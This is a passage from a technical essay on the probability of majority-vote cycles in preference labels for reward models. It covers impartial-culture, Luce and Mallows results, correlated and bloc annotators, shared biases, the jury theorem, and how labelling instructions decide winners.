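| 7 | 92.5 | 85.0 | 78.5 | 72.9 | 68.2 | 64.1 |
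| Limit for many | 91.2 | 82.5 | 74.9 | 68.5 | 63.1 | 58.5 |

In the limit for many annotators, the chance is down to 51 per cent for ten responses.

With an odd panel and three responses, having no Condorcet winner is the same as having a cycle. With four or more responses, one can beat all the others while those others form a cycle, so cycles are more common than the table suggests. For three annotators and four responses, the table implies that 11.1 per cent of profiles have no winner. Other profiles have a winner and a cycle among the remaining three responses. Any three responses form a cycle in 1 profile out of 18. The fourth response can then take any of four places in each annotator's ranking, and it beats the other three in 17 of the 64 combinations. Any of the four responses could be the winner, so the chance of a winner with a cycle below it is 4 × 1/18 × 17/64, or 5.9 per cent.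 The total chance of a cycle is 17.0 per cent.

The relevant figure is 11.1 per cent for a developer who only wants to pick the best response, and 17.0 per cent for one who wants a reward score that matches every majority.

Cycles are much more likely if different annotators judge each pair. Tsetlin and colleagues point out that n responses have 2 to the power n(n − 1)/2 possible majority relations, of which only n! are free of cycles. When every comparison is an independent coin toss, all those relations are equally likely, so a cycle occurs 62.5 per cent of the time with four responses and 88 per cent with five.

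### Very large numbers of responses

In 1968, Mark Garman and Morton Kamien conjectured that for any fixed panel of three or more, the chance of a Condorcet winner falls to zero as responses are added. Robert May proved it in 1971 and found the exact rate for three annotators. The rate for larger panels stayed open for about fifty years, until Sauermann (2022), in *On the probability of a Condorcet winner*, found it for every odd number m:

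$$P(\text{Condorcet winner}) \approx C_m\, n^{-(m-1)/(m+1)}$$

The constant $C_m$ depends only on the number of annotators. For three annotators the formula is 2.78/√n, which gives about 9 per cent for 1,000 responses and 3 per cent for 10,000. It isn't meant for small sets of responses. For eight responses it gives 98 per cent, but the true figure is 73 per cent. With five annotators the exponent of n is −2/3, and it approaches −1 as the number of annotators grows.

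Majority comparisons could still give a useful order without a Condorcet winner if only a few responses at the top were in dispute. Voting theorists call this disputed group the Smith set, or top cycle, which is the smallest group of responses whose members all beat every response outside it. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only member of the top cycle. Otherwise, with an odd number of annotators, the top cycle has at least three members, and a single majority cycle runs through all of them.

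Berchenko and Liu (October 2026) proved in *On the Cardinality of the Smith Set Under Impartial Culture* that, for a fixed odd panel of at least three annotators under impartial culture, the chance that the top cycle contains all n responses approaches one as n grows. The chance that it leaves out at least one response shrinks at the same rate as the chance of a Condorcet winner. In-between sizes are much rarer. With three annotators, the chance of a top cycle of exactly three responses falls in proportion to n to the power −3/2, while the chance of a single winner falls in proportion to n to the power −1/2.

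With a very large pool of equally good responses, a chain of majority wins usually leads from any response to any other, so there is no clear top group. This is much less common in small pools. With three annotators and four responses, a cycle includes all four only 5.2 per cent of the time.

### When some responses are better than others

Real slates contain good and bad answers, and two standard models allow for this. The Luce model gives each response a positive weight, λ. An annotator picks a first choice, with each response's probability proportional to its weight, then picks a second from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. With weights of 4, 2 and 1 for A, B and C, the ranking A ≻ B ≻ C has probability 4/7 × 2/3, or 38 per cent. When all the weights are equal, the model reduces to impartial culture.

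In the Luce model, an annotator prefers response $i$ to response $j$ with probability $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\lambda_j)$. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with the logarithm of each response's weight $\lambda$ as its score. The Luce model is therefore a natural test case for reward models, because their usual assumption holds exactly in the population.

The Mallows model starts from a reference ranking $r_0$ instead. The probability of any ranking r is proportional to

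$$e^{-\rho\, d(r,\,r_0)}$$

where d counts the swaps of neighbouring responses needed to turn r into the reference, and ρ sets how closely annotators keep to it. Setting ρ to zero gives impartial culture. Caizergues, Durand and colleagues (2025), in *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates*, explain that researchers often use this model when they think of the reference as a hidden truth and of ρ as the annotators' skill.

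Both models make cycles rarer than under impartial culture in small cases. With three annotators and three responses, cycles occur 5.6 per cent of the time under impartial culture, 2.5 per cent under a Luce model with weights 4, 2 and 1, and 3.1 per cent under a Mallows model in which each swap halves a ranking's probability.

Yet Liu and colleagues proved that differences in quality don't prevent cycles when there are enough responses. Their theorem covers any fixed panel of three or more annotators, odd or even, who draw rankings independently from the same Luce model. All the weights must lie between two positive limits, A and B, which stay the same as responses are added. Then

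$$P(\text{some cycle}) \ge 1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n}$$

so the chance of avoiding every cycle falls exponentially in the number of responses. Under impartial culture, the same constants c₁ and c₂ work for every panel size. In the general Luce model they depend on m, A and B.

The proof divides the responses into non-overlapping groups of three. An annotator's rankings within different groups are independent, so each group is a separate chance for a cycle. A panel of four annotators needs groups of four, because a cycle of three requires nine votes, three for each step, and each annotator can supply at most two. With three annotators under impartial culture, each group avoids a cycle with probability 17/18, so 41 groups, or 123 responses, are enough for a 90 per cent chance of a cycle. The actual number needed is smaller, because this calculation leaves out cycles that mix responses from different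 groups.

With unequal weights, the guarantee becomes very weak as the panel grows. For three annotators, or for five or more, the chance of a cycle is at least

$$1 - \exp\!\left(-\Big(\frac{A^2}{6B^2}\Big)^{m}\cdot\frac{n-2}{3}\right)$$

If the largest weight is twice the smallest, this bound needs about 95,000 responses to guarantee a 90 per cent chance of a cycle with three annotators, and about 55 million with five. These numbers come from a crude method of proof and are a poor guide to when cycles really become common. But the results on large panels show why the bound has to weaken as annotators are added.

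In the Luce model, the probability that a Condorcet winner exists also falls towards zero as responses are added, at the same rate as under impartial culture apart from logarithmic factors. This happens even when one response is a strong favourite. If each of three annotators prefers it to any given rival with probability 90 per cent, a particular rival still beats it 2.8 per cent of the time, and as rivals are added it becomes nearly certain that at least one will. Liu and colleagues also show that this conclusion holds when a minority of annotators rank in any way they like, even by coordinating with each other. In a panel of seven, two can do so, provided they are independent of the other five.

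### More annotators instead of more responses

List (2001), in *Some Remarks on the Probability of Cycles*, fixes the number of options at three and lets the number of voters grow. Each voter independently draws a strict ranking from the same distribution, and almost any distribution is allowed. The chance of a cycle as the number of voters grows depends on whether the population itself has a majority cycle.

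If the population has a cycle, the chance that the panel has one tends to one as the panel grows. If the population has no cycle, the chance tends to zero, except in some borderline cases that List's two propositions do not cover. Impartial culture is one of these cases because the population ties on every pair.

List calls impartial culture an unstable limiting case because arbitrarily small changes to it can send the chance of a cycle to zero or to one. For example, moving a little probability from C ≻ A ≻ B to A ≻ B ≻ C sends the chance to zero. List expects zero to be the more common result, because the conditions for it are easier to meet and observers rarely find cycles in practice.

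However, the instability is noticeable only in very large panels. If one percentage point is moved, the population prefers A to C by 51 to 49. The majority of a 101-person panel would still prefer C to A about 42 per cent of the time, so the panel's chance of a cycle would hardly change.

Tsetlin and colleagues also study three options and a growing number of independent voters, but they let individual rankings include ties. They assume that the population's majority relation, counting ties, is transitive. The chance of a cycle then stays above zero in the limit only if the population ties on all three pairs, and it is highest under impartial culture, at 8.8 per cent.

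The first half of the result has a short proof. Suppose the population prefers A to B. By transitivity, it also prefers A to C or C to B. Suppose it prefers A to C. A cycle in one direction requires C to beat A, and a cycle in the other requires B to beat A. Each reverses one of the population's preferences, and the chance of such a reversal goes to zero as the panel grows. The other case works the same way.

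Tsetlin and colleagues conjecture that impartial culture is also the worst case for more than three options, but they haven't proved it. Their example shows that it isn't the worst case for panels of limited size. Suppose 50.2 per cent of the population ranks A ≻ B ≻ C, 24.9 per cent ranks C ≻ A ≻ B and 24.9 per cent ranks B ≻ C ≻ A. The population order is A, B, C, with about 75 per cent preferring A to B and B to C, but only 50.2 per cent preferring A to C. A panel of 101 will almost certainly get the first two pairs right, but it will get the third wrong about 48 per cent of the time, which creates a cycle. Reducing that chance to 10 per cent would take about 100,000 annotators.

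Cycles can be more likely when the population's preferences are themselves cyclic, and Sauermann identified the worst case. If annotators draw their rankings independently from the same distribution, a Condorcet winner is least likely when that distribution gives equal probability to one ranking and each of its rotations. For three responses, the chance of a cycle is therefore at most 22 per cent with three annotators and 37 per cent with five. These limits require no assumptions about the responses, so they are useful when a developer knows nothing about the population.

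### Why the results agree

Liu and colleagues find that cycles become certain, while List and Tsetlin and colleagues find that they normally vanish. The theorems let different quantities grow:

| Source | Responses | Annotators | Population | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | growing | fixed, 3 or more | Luce, bounded weights | some cycle: chance 1 |
| Sauermann | growing | fixed, odd, 3 or more | impartial culture | Condorcet winner: chance 0 |
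| Berchenko and Liu | growing | fixed, odd, 3 or more | impartial culture | one cycle through all responses: chance 1 |
| List | 3 | growing, odd | any strict rankings except borderline cases | cycle: chance 0, or 1 if the population is cyclic |
| Tsetlin and colleagues | 3 | growing | transitive majority, ties allowed | cycle: chance 0 unless all pairs tie |
| Caizergues and colleagues | fixed | growing | Mallows, ρ above 0 | top of the reference is Condorcet winner: chance 1 |

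In the Luce model, most of the population prefers whichever response has the greater weight. If all the weights differ, the population's majority order follows the weights and contains no cycle, so any cycle in a panel's votes must come from having too few annotators.

With a fixed set of responses, every majority eventually matches the population's preference as annotators are added, so the chance of a cycle goes to zero. In the same model, the chance goes to one if the panel is fixed and responses are added. The panel then has more pairs to get wrong, and many of them are close because the new weights have to fit between the same two limits. Which result applies depends on the order in which the numbers of annotators and responses grow. This is why the bound of Liu and colleagues has to weaken with m when the weights differ.

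Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, shows how fast panels improve. If a share p of the population, more than half, prefers one response to another, a panel of m independent annotators fails to give it a majority with probability at most

$$e^{-2m(p-1/2)^2}$$

For p = 0.6, the bound is 13 per cent with 101 annotators and 0.004 per cent with 501. This is cautious, since the true chance of a wrong majority with 101 annotators is about 2 per cent. On the same pair, three annotators reach the wrong majority 35 per cent of the time, and five do so 32 per cent.

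If the population's majority preferences contain no cycle, the panel's votes can form one only if the panel's majority is wrong on at least one pair. The chance of a cycle is therefore at most the sum of the chances of a wrong majority on each pair. Nine responses have 36 pairs, so if the population splits at least 60 to 40 on each, a panel of 501 has a cycle at most 0.16 per cent of the time. For closer contests, where every pair splits at least 55 to 45, Tsetlin and colleagues find that 951 voters are enough to keep the chance of a wrong majority to 0.1 per cent per pair, which limits the chance of a cycle among nine responses to 3.6 per cent.

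### Which limit fits a labelling project

If each comparison gets three to five labels, m is only three to five, no matter how many annotators a company employs. The many-annotator limit therefore rarely applies to the votes a developer has collected.

With only four to eight responses per prompt, the exact figures for small panels are a better guide than any limit. If three or five annotators ranked the whole slate and all the responses were equally good, between 11 and 33 per cent of slates would have no Condorcet winner. Clear differences in quality should usually lower that share. Slates of near-identical responses, such as several samples from one well-trained model, are closer to impartial culture.

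A language model can write an almost endless number of responses to one prompt, which Berchenko and Liu give as a reason to study a fixed panel with a growing pool of responses. Nobody asks the panel to rank the whole pool, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that labellers usually rank only a few responses. But a reward model can score any response in the pool. The theorem for a growing pool therefore limits how well any score could match the majorities that the same few annotators would produce across all the responses. It doesn't predict how often the collected labels will contain a cycle.

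Most developers presumably care less about those annotators than about the people they represent, so the relevant results are the ones for many annotators, even though the data come from a small panel. If the population's majorities are consistent, any cycle in the panel's votes is a sampling error that more labels would remove. If the population's majorities form a cycle, more labels would make it clearer. Only tests on the collected data can distinguish these two cases.

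## Estimating the chance of a cycle when annotators' rankings are correlated

Annotators on the same project rarely rank independently. They read the same guidelines, talk to each other, and may know that their employer checks how often they agree with colleagues. The resulting correlation can make a majority cycle rarer or more common, depending on which annotators rank similarly and how similar their rankings are.

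An overall measure of similarity isn't enough to predict cycles. *Social homogeneity and Condorcet's paradox* (Fishburn and Gehrlein, 1980) measures similarity by squaring the share of voters who hold each of the six rankings of three candidates and adding the squares. Three equal groups with different rankings always score 1/3, but a cycle is certain if the rankings are A ≻ B ≻ C, B ≻ C ≻ A and C ≻ A ≻ B, and impossible if they are A ≻ B ≻ C, B ≻ A ≻ C and B ≻ C ≻ A, because nobody ranks B last. Impartial culture scores only 1/6, yet its chance of a cycle falls between the two. Fishburn and Gehrlein found that a higher score reliably means a lower chance of a cycle only under special conditions, such as when every ranking is as common as its reverse.

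### Influence across the whole pool

*A Statistical Mechanics Model for the Emergence of Consensus* (Raffaelli and Marsili, 2004) applies a physics model of magnets to voting. Each voter has a private ranking but also wants to match the majority, and a weight between 0 and 1 sets how much conformity matters. If the weight is above one half, unanimous voting is stable, because even a voter whose private ranking is the exact reverse of everyone else's has no reason to vote differently.

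Koehler and Mossel (2020), in *A Phase Transition in Arrow's Theorem*, analysed a version without private rankings and proved exact results about it. For m annotators with rankings $r_1, \dots, r_m$, the probability of a profile is proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\beta}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} d(r_i, r_j)\right)$$

where d counts the pairs of responses on which two annotators disagree. The strength of influence, β, makes profiles with more disagreement less likely. Setting it to zero gives impartial culture. Each annotator taken alone is still equally likely to hold any ranking, so no response is better than another and influence changes only how the rankings go together. One way to picture this is that annotators reconsider their rankings one at a time, in random order, each leaning slightly towards the average vote of the others.

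For three responses and a very large pool, Koehler and Mossel proved that

$$P(\text{Condorcet winner}) \to \begin{cases} \dfrac{3}{2\pi}\arccos\left(\dfrac{3}{4\beta-9}\right) & \text{if } \beta < 3/4 \\[2ex] 1 & \text{if } \beta > 3/4 \end{cases}$$

At β = 0 this equals Guilbaud's figure. The table below also gives the chance of a cycle for a panel of three, which is the sum of the model's probabilities for those of the 216 profiles that produce a cycle.

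| Strength β | Chance of a cycle, 3 annotators | Chance of a cycle, limit for many |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6% | 8.8% |
| 0.25 | 4.2% | 6.6% |
| 0.5 | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| 0.7 | 1.9% | 0.9% |
| 1 | 1.0% | 0% |

Conformity makes cycles less likely because an annotator with a consistent ranking can match all three verdicts of an ordered majority, but at most two verdicts of a circular one. Annotators who follow the crowd therefore strengthen an ordered lead more than a circular one. The three majority margins (A over B, B over C and C over A) define a point in space. A cycle needs all three to have the same sign, so the point has to lie fairly close to the line on which they are equal. In Koehler and Mossel's calculations, the variance in any direction perpendicular to that line is 4 times the variance along it at β = 0, 10 times at β = 0.5 and 46 times at β = 0.7. The ratio grows without limit as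 β approaches 3/4.

Below the threshold, random variation in the annotators' rankings keeps pulling each vote back towards an even split, and the gap between the two sides is typically proportional to √m. Above it, influence is strong enough to sustain a lead that began by chance, so the pool settles near one of the six rankings and the gap grows in proportion to m. At β = 1, for example, the model's equations give about 76 per cent of annotators preferring the first response to the second, the same share preferring the second to the third, and 92 per cent preferring the first to the third. The chance of a cycle then falls exponentially as annotators are added. Because the model treats the responses as equally good, chance determines which ranking wins, and a consistent order is not evidence that the order is correct.

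The influence between any two annotators can be barely noticeable. With 101 annotators and β = 0.5, two annotators agree on a given pair of responses about 51 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Across the whole pool, that small excess more than halves the chance of a cycle. But a panel of three, which is closer to the usual size, has no threshold, as the middle column of the table shows.

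Berg (1985), in *Paradox of voting under an urn model*, uses an urn to model dependence between annotators' rankings. The urn starts with one ball for each possible ranking. Each annotator draws a ball, adopts its ranking, and returns it with *a* extra copies, which makes later annotators more likely to draw the same ranking. With three annotators and three responses, the chance of a cycle is 1/((6 + *a*)(3 + *a*)), which is 5.6 per cent with no extra copies, 3.6 per cent with one and 0.9 per cent with six.

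The figure for one copy matches the earlier figure from the model where every division of the annotators is equally likely. They match because, for any positive number of copies, the urn gives the same probabilities as independent draws from a population whose shares of each ranking are random. So we can't tell from one batch of rankings whether the annotators copied each other or came from a population with strong shared preferences.

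### More responses can make agreement easier

When annotators don't influence one another, a consistent majority order becomes less likely as responses are added. Raffaelli and Marsili found that conformity can reverse this. In the version without private rankings, by their estimate, the pool should settle on one order once β exceeds 3/(n + 1) for n responses, which is 0.75 for three responses, 0.5 for five and 0.3 for nine. With β at 0.4 and a large pool, three responses have a cycle about 5 per cent of the time, but with nine responses the pool should settle on one order.

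They attribute this to the fact that each annotator's ranking must be consistent, which rules out a growing share of the possible combinations of pairwise votes as responses are added. When an annotator moves towards the majority on one pair, their votes on other pairs therefore tend to move too. In one of their examples, where voters also have private rankings, the chance of a consistent majority first falls as options are added and then rises again.

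For more than three responses, the exact threshold hasn't been proved. Koehler and Mossel proved that for n responses it lies between 1/(n − 1) and 3/(n + 1), or between 0.125 and 0.3 for nine responses. They conjecture that the threshold equals the upper bound. They also expect, but haven't proved, that a Condorcet winner is almost certain above the threshold.

Letting annotators answer each pair separately, without keeping to a ranking, removes the benefit. Raffaelli and Marsili found that the threshold is then 1 however many responses there are, and that the pool reaches agreement on each pair independently. With three responses, a strongly conformist pool with no private preferences would therefore produce a cycle 25 per cent of the time, the same rate as if a coin toss decided each pair, and nearly every annotator would have voted for all three preferences in the cycle. Asking for complete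 rankings is a simple way to prevent this.

### Influence only within pairs

Some annotators influence only one colleague. Koehler and Mossel studied this by dividing a large pool into pairs, with influence only within each pair. As the influence grows from zero, the chance of a Condorcet winner among three responses rises from 91.2 per cent to a maximum of 92.9 per cent, then falls back towards 91.2 per cent, with no threshold.

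At the maximum, partners agree on a pair of responses about 77 per cent of the time. This is far more than the 51 per cent in the pool-wide example, but it reduces the chance of a cycle only from 8.8 to 7.1 per cent. Many weak correlations across the whole pool do more to prevent cycles than a few strong ones, because they push everyone towards the same majority.

The figure returns to 91.2 per cent because 100 annotators who form 50 pairs of exact copies produce the same majorities as 50 annotators would, with every vote count doubled. The effective pool is therefore 50, and since 50 and 100 are both large, the chance of a cycle hardly changes. The same applies to groups of three or four exact copies, provided the groups stay small compared with the pool.

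The loss matters more in a small panel. Ten annotators in five identical pairs have the same 6.9 per cent chance of a cycle as five independent annotators. Copying also makes the majority less reliable when one response is more popular. If 60 per cent of the population prefers that response, the majority of nine independent annotators is wrong 27 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for three annotators who are each counted three times.

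Language models that act as annotators can lose much of their independence without any contact. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers, mainly on whether one sentence follows from another, and measured how often they made mistakes on the same items. A standard formula from survey statistics turns the average correlation φ between k judges into an effective number of votes:

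$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\varphi}$$

With an average correlation of 0.39, nine model judges provided about 2.2 independent votes. On a task where the models chose the better of two responses, they provided 2.0. Models from different developers were almost as correlated as models from the same one, so mixing developers didn't help much. By the same formula, ten human labels per item provided between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes.

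The effective number of votes isn't a reliable guide to cycles, though. For the pool-wide example with 101 annotators and β = 0.5, the formula gives about 36 effective votes. A panel of about 36 independent annotators would have a cycle more than 8 per cent of the time under impartial culture, compared with about 3.9 per cent in the model. Kohli measured shared errors, which indicate how reliable a majority vote is on one question but not whether the majority's answers to several questions are consistent with each other.

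### Blocs that agree internally

Agreement within groups can also cause cycles. If three groups of equal size each hold a different one of the basic cycle's three rankings, they produce a cycle whatever their size, just as three single raters do in *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026).

Annotators within a group don't have to agree perfectly. Suppose 99 annotators are split into three groups of 33, and each annotator follows their group's ranking with some fixed probability and otherwise ranks at random. A normal approximation gives the figures below. The last two columns show how often two annotators agree on a pair, averaged over the three pairs.

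| Chance of following the group | Chance of a cycle | Agreement within a group | Agreement between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 46% | 53% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 92% | 63% | 46% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 33% |

Here stronger agreement makes cycles more likely, whereas it makes them less likely in the pool-wide model. Koehler and Mossel expect a similar effect if people influence each other mainly within a few close-knit communities that have little contact with one another.

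The chance of a cycle also depends on how the developer recruits from these groups. Three annotators drawn independently from a population split equally among the three rankings form a cycle 22 per cent of the time, the upper limit that Sauermann found. If the developer deliberately hires one person from each group, the chance is 100 per cent. The population's majorities form a cycle in both cases and the balanced panel makes it visible, so this isn't an argument against a diverse panel.

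Real groups are rarely equal. Consider one with 45 per cent of the annotators, who rank A ≻ B ≻ C, and another with 35 per cent, who rank B ≻ C ≻ A. The result depends on what the remaining 20 per cent think:

| Ranking of the 20% group | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? | Majority order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C ≻ A ≻ B | A, 65% | B, 80% | C, 55% | cycle |
| C ≻ B ≻ A | B, 55% | B, 80% | C, 55% | B ≻ C ≻ A |
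| A ≻ C ≻ B | A, 65% | B, 80% | A, 65% | A ≻ B ≻ C |

The group sizes are the same in every row, so the only way to find the majority result is to check each pair. In the second row, the majority order matches the ranking of the second-largest group, even though the largest group is ten points bigger.

*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the case in the first row, with three types of annotator whose rankings are rotations of one another. As in Feld and Grofman's cancelling argument, the majority preferences form a cycle whenever each type makes up less than half of the population.

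A small panel will often miss such a cycle. If the developer draws annotators independently from the population in the first row, the chance of a cycle is 19 per cent with three annotators, 30 per cent with five and about 84 per cent with 101. The chance is still below 100 per cent with 101 annotators because C leads A by only 55 to 45.

### What to estimate from a pilot

These are models of voters, not measurements of annotators, so nobody should apply a value of β from the examples above to a labelling project. The models are useful for deciding what to look for in a pilot: how much annotators agree within and between groups, and whether the groups' rankings form a cycle.

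In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) give a practical way to measure the first two. They score agreement among the members of a group and agreement between members and everyone else, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They then divide the first score by the second, and a ratio above 1 suggests that the group has a view of its own. To check whether the result could be luck, they shuffle the annotators' demographic details many times and count how often random groups give a result at least as extreme.

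They applied this to 350 chatbot conversations that 104 people had each labelled for safety. White men's agreement was 0.218 among themselves and 0.173 with others, a ratio of 1.26. Asian women had a ratio of 0.54, so they agreed more with outsiders than with each other. Neither age nor gender alone showed a significant effect, but some combinations of race and gender did. Some groups had only nine members, though, and the useful groupings may be quite different on another task.

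Agreement figures aren't enough to tell whether the groups' rankings form a cycle. In the 99-annotator example, the chance of a cycle was 46 per cent, with 53 per cent agreement within groups and 49 per cent between them. Groups with a common line could have equally modest agreement figures and no cycle. The pilot therefore needs annotators from every group to rank the same responses. For each pair of responses, the developer can then multiply each group's vote share by the group's share of the intended pool, add up the results, and see which response wins. This is safer than comparing one typical ranking per group, which doesn't show how closely the group was divided.

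To get another useful figure, we can find the share of annotators who rank each response last and take the smallest. With three responses, this figure is zero when preferences are single-peaked and highest when each response comes last for exactly a third of annotators. *The impact of group coherence on the likelihood of voting paradoxes* (Gehrlein and Lepelley, 2010) shows that, in the second case, the chance of a Condorcet winner is 75 per cent if the electorate is large and all the divisions of voters that meet this condition are equally likely.

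The pilot also has to be large enough to include the smaller groups. In the 45/35/20 example, the smallest group determines whether there is a cycle, and a pilot of ten randomly chosen annotators has an 11 per cent chance of including nobody from that group.

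## Writing instructions and allowing for shared biases

Agreement across the whole pool of annotators makes majority cycles rarer, whether it comes from good judgement, clear instructions or a bad habit they all share. The labels can look the same in each case, so a majority order without cycles can still be consistently wrong.

### Quality, shared bias and private noise

A simple model separates these causes. Suppose annotator $i$ gives response $y$ the value

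$$u_i(y) = q(y) + b(y) + \varepsilon_i(y)$$

and prefers the response with the higher total. Here $q$ is the response's quality, $b$ is a bias that all the annotators share, and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise private to one annotator.

Suppose response A is better than response B by 1, but B is longer, and the annotators' shared preference for length adds 1.5 to their rating of B. On average, they then rate B 0.5 higher than A. If the noise in the difference is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, each annotator picks B with probability Φ(0.5/2), or about 60 per cent, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

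| Annotators | Majority picks A, without the bias | Majority picks B, with the bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 60% |
| 3 | 77% | 65% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 98% |

Adding annotators averages out the private noise and leaves quality plus bias. With a bias of 0.9 instead of 1.5, A would still be 0.1 ahead, and a large enough panel would almost always choose it, but with a bias of 1.1 it would almost always choose B.

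The same bias also removes cycles. Take three equally good responses whose lengths add 0, 1 and 2 to their value. A panel of 101 would produce a cycle about 9 per cent of the time without the bias and almost never with it, because quality plus bias is a single number for each response. The majority order runs from longest to shortest, and it would pass any test for cycles.

Shared biases can be too small to notice in a handful of labels. In an experiment in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), participants chose between versions of a text that differed in how many typical language-model words they contained. They chose the version with more of these words 52.4 per cent of the time. If every annotator independently had that leaning, a majority vote among three would favour that version 54 per cent of the time, and a vote among 1,001 would favour it 94 per cent of the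 time. For texts containing "nuanced", participants chose the version with more such words only 46.6 per cent of the time, possibly because that word stood out to them.

### The jury theorem and correlated errors

The usual argument for majority labels is a theorem from the same 1785 work in which Condorcet described voting cycles. Suppose one of two responses is better, and each annotator independently picks it with probability p. If p is above one half, adding annotators raises the majority's accuracy towards 100 per cent. If p is below one half, adding annotators lowers it, and one annotator does better than any larger panel.

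Adding two annotators to an odd-sized panel can change the result only if the original margin was one vote and both new annotators vote for the losing side. If each annotator is right with probability p, a result with a one-vote margin is wrong with probability 1 − p, because the other votes cancel. In that case, the new annotators correct a wrong result with probability (1 − p)p² and reverse a correct one with probability p(1 − p)². A correction is more likely than a reversal of a correct result exactly when p is above one half.

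In the length example p is 40 per cent, so adding annotators makes the majority more likely to be wrong. The theorem also assumes that there is a right answer. If two annotators like different tones, neither has made an error, and a larger panel gives a better estimate of which tone is more popular.

Shared biases break the assumption of independence too. Suppose the better response leads by 1 in quality on every pair. The shared bias varies from pair to pair and can favour either response, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1.5. With the same private noise as before, one annotator is right 66 per cent of the time, a majority vote of nine is right 72 per cent of the time, and a majority vote of 101 about 74 per cent. No panel can exceed 75 per cent, because on the remaining quarter of the pairs the bias towards the worse response is larger than the difference in quality. If the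 errors were independent, a majority vote of 101 annotators with the same 66 per cent accuracy would be right on more than 99.9 per cent of pairs.

Kohli measured a gap of this kind in the panel of nine language models described earlier. If the models had kept their individual error rates but erred independently, their majority would have been right about 94 per cent of the time on the main dataset. It was right 72.0 per cent of the time, almost the same as the best single model (71.8 per cent). Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9.1 per cent of items. This is a serious problem for anyone who filters data by agreement, because developers often trust unanimous votes most.

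### The effective number of annotators

The formula that reduced Kohli's nine models to about two votes comes from the variance of an average. If $m$ annotators' errors all have variance $\sigma^2$ and any two of them have correlation $\rho$, the average error has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\big(1 + (m-1)\rho\big)$$

The effective number of annotators is the number of independent annotators whose average would have the same variance as the average of $m$ annotators with correlation $\rho$. It equals $m/(1+(m-1)\rho)$. With a correlation of 0.2, fifty annotators are equivalent to about 4.6 independent ones, and a thousand are equivalent to just under 5, because the effective number cannot exceed $1/\rho$.

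This correlation is between annotators' errors, so measuring it requires pairs with trusted answers. Raw agreement isn't a substitute, since good annotators also agree when both are right.

The formula describes a panel's precision, but a precise panel can still be biased. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) separate these two problems in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, which considers annotators whose preferences shift under sustained stress. If a share f of the labels is produced under such stress and preferences shift by δ, the overall vote moves by fδ, whatever the correlation. With a fifth of labels affected and a shift of 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the favoured response then scores about 0.12 higher.

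Correlation among annotators then makes the shift harder to measure. As an illustration, if 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 inside each group, they provide about as much information as 48 independent annotators. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present their account as a hypothesis, with a plan for auditing it, and say that nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF annotators.

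### Annotators who put different criteria first

Instructions are the main way a developer can make annotators agree on purpose. Suppose a user asks how to reset a router and the instructions tell annotators to consider accuracy, brevity and tone. The three responses are:

| Response | Factual errors | Words | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 300 | neutral |
| B | 1 | 60 | brusque |
| C | 2 | 120 | warm |

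An annotator who puts accuracy first ranks the responses A ≻ B ≻ C, one who puts brevity first ranks them B ≻ C ≻ A, and one who puts tone first ranks them C ≻ A ≻ B. All three have followed the instructions, but together their rankings form the basic majority-rule cycle. A single annotator who considers all three criteria can also end up with circular preferences. *ELSPR* (2025) describes language models that do this when one response is more rigorous, another more vivid and another richer.

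The instructions could settle the matter in several ways:

| Instruction | Majority result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy first, then brevity, then tone | A ≻ B ≻ C |
| Brevity first, then tone, then accuracy | B ≻ C ≻ A |
| Tone first, then accuracy, then brevity | C ≻ A ≻ B |
| Judge accuracy only | A ≻ B ≻ C |
| Weigh the criteria as you see fit | cycle |

Each of the first four rows is unanimous if the annotators make no mistakes. The first three instructions still produce three different winners from the same annotators and responses, so whoever wrote the instructions determined the winner and had the power of a decisive voter without casting a vote. Under the accuracy-first instruction, for example, all three annotators choose A over C, although two of them would have preferred C without it. A developer who looked only at agreement would miss this and conclude that any of the four instructions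 had solved the problem.

#### Ranking the criteria

There is a good case for giving the author this power. A developer usually has some responsibility for what its model does, and may have reasons annotators don't know about for putting accuracy first. The priorities are also written down, so others can read them and object. Clear guidelines can improve the labels too. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) compares language models given a minimal description of an annotation task with models also given the original human guidelines. The guidelines substantially improved performance for every model and dataset.

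A strict ranking of criteria is crude, however, because under the accuracy-first rule one trivial error outweighs any difference in length or tone. Numerical weights are more flexible, and they also prevent cycles if everyone uses the same weights and agrees on how each response scores, but whoever writes the instructions must still choose the weights.

A single priority order may not suit every prompt either. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives each pair of responses its own guideline, which a language model drafts from the conversation. Human annotators check and edit the guidelines for the pairs they verify. This adapts the criteria to the question, but it also gives the drafting model some of the instruction writer's power.

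#### Naming one dimension

The jury theorem is most likely to apply when annotators are asked only which response is more accurate, because they are then trying to measure the same thing and there is often a right answer to test them against. A similarly narrow question can also work for matters of taste if the responses can be ordered along one dimension, because preferences are then likely to be single-peaked.

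The same problem arises when the developer has to combine the answers. In the router example, separate questions about accuracy, brevity and tone would give the same three rankings that formed a cycle, with each ranking coming from a criterion instead of an annotator.

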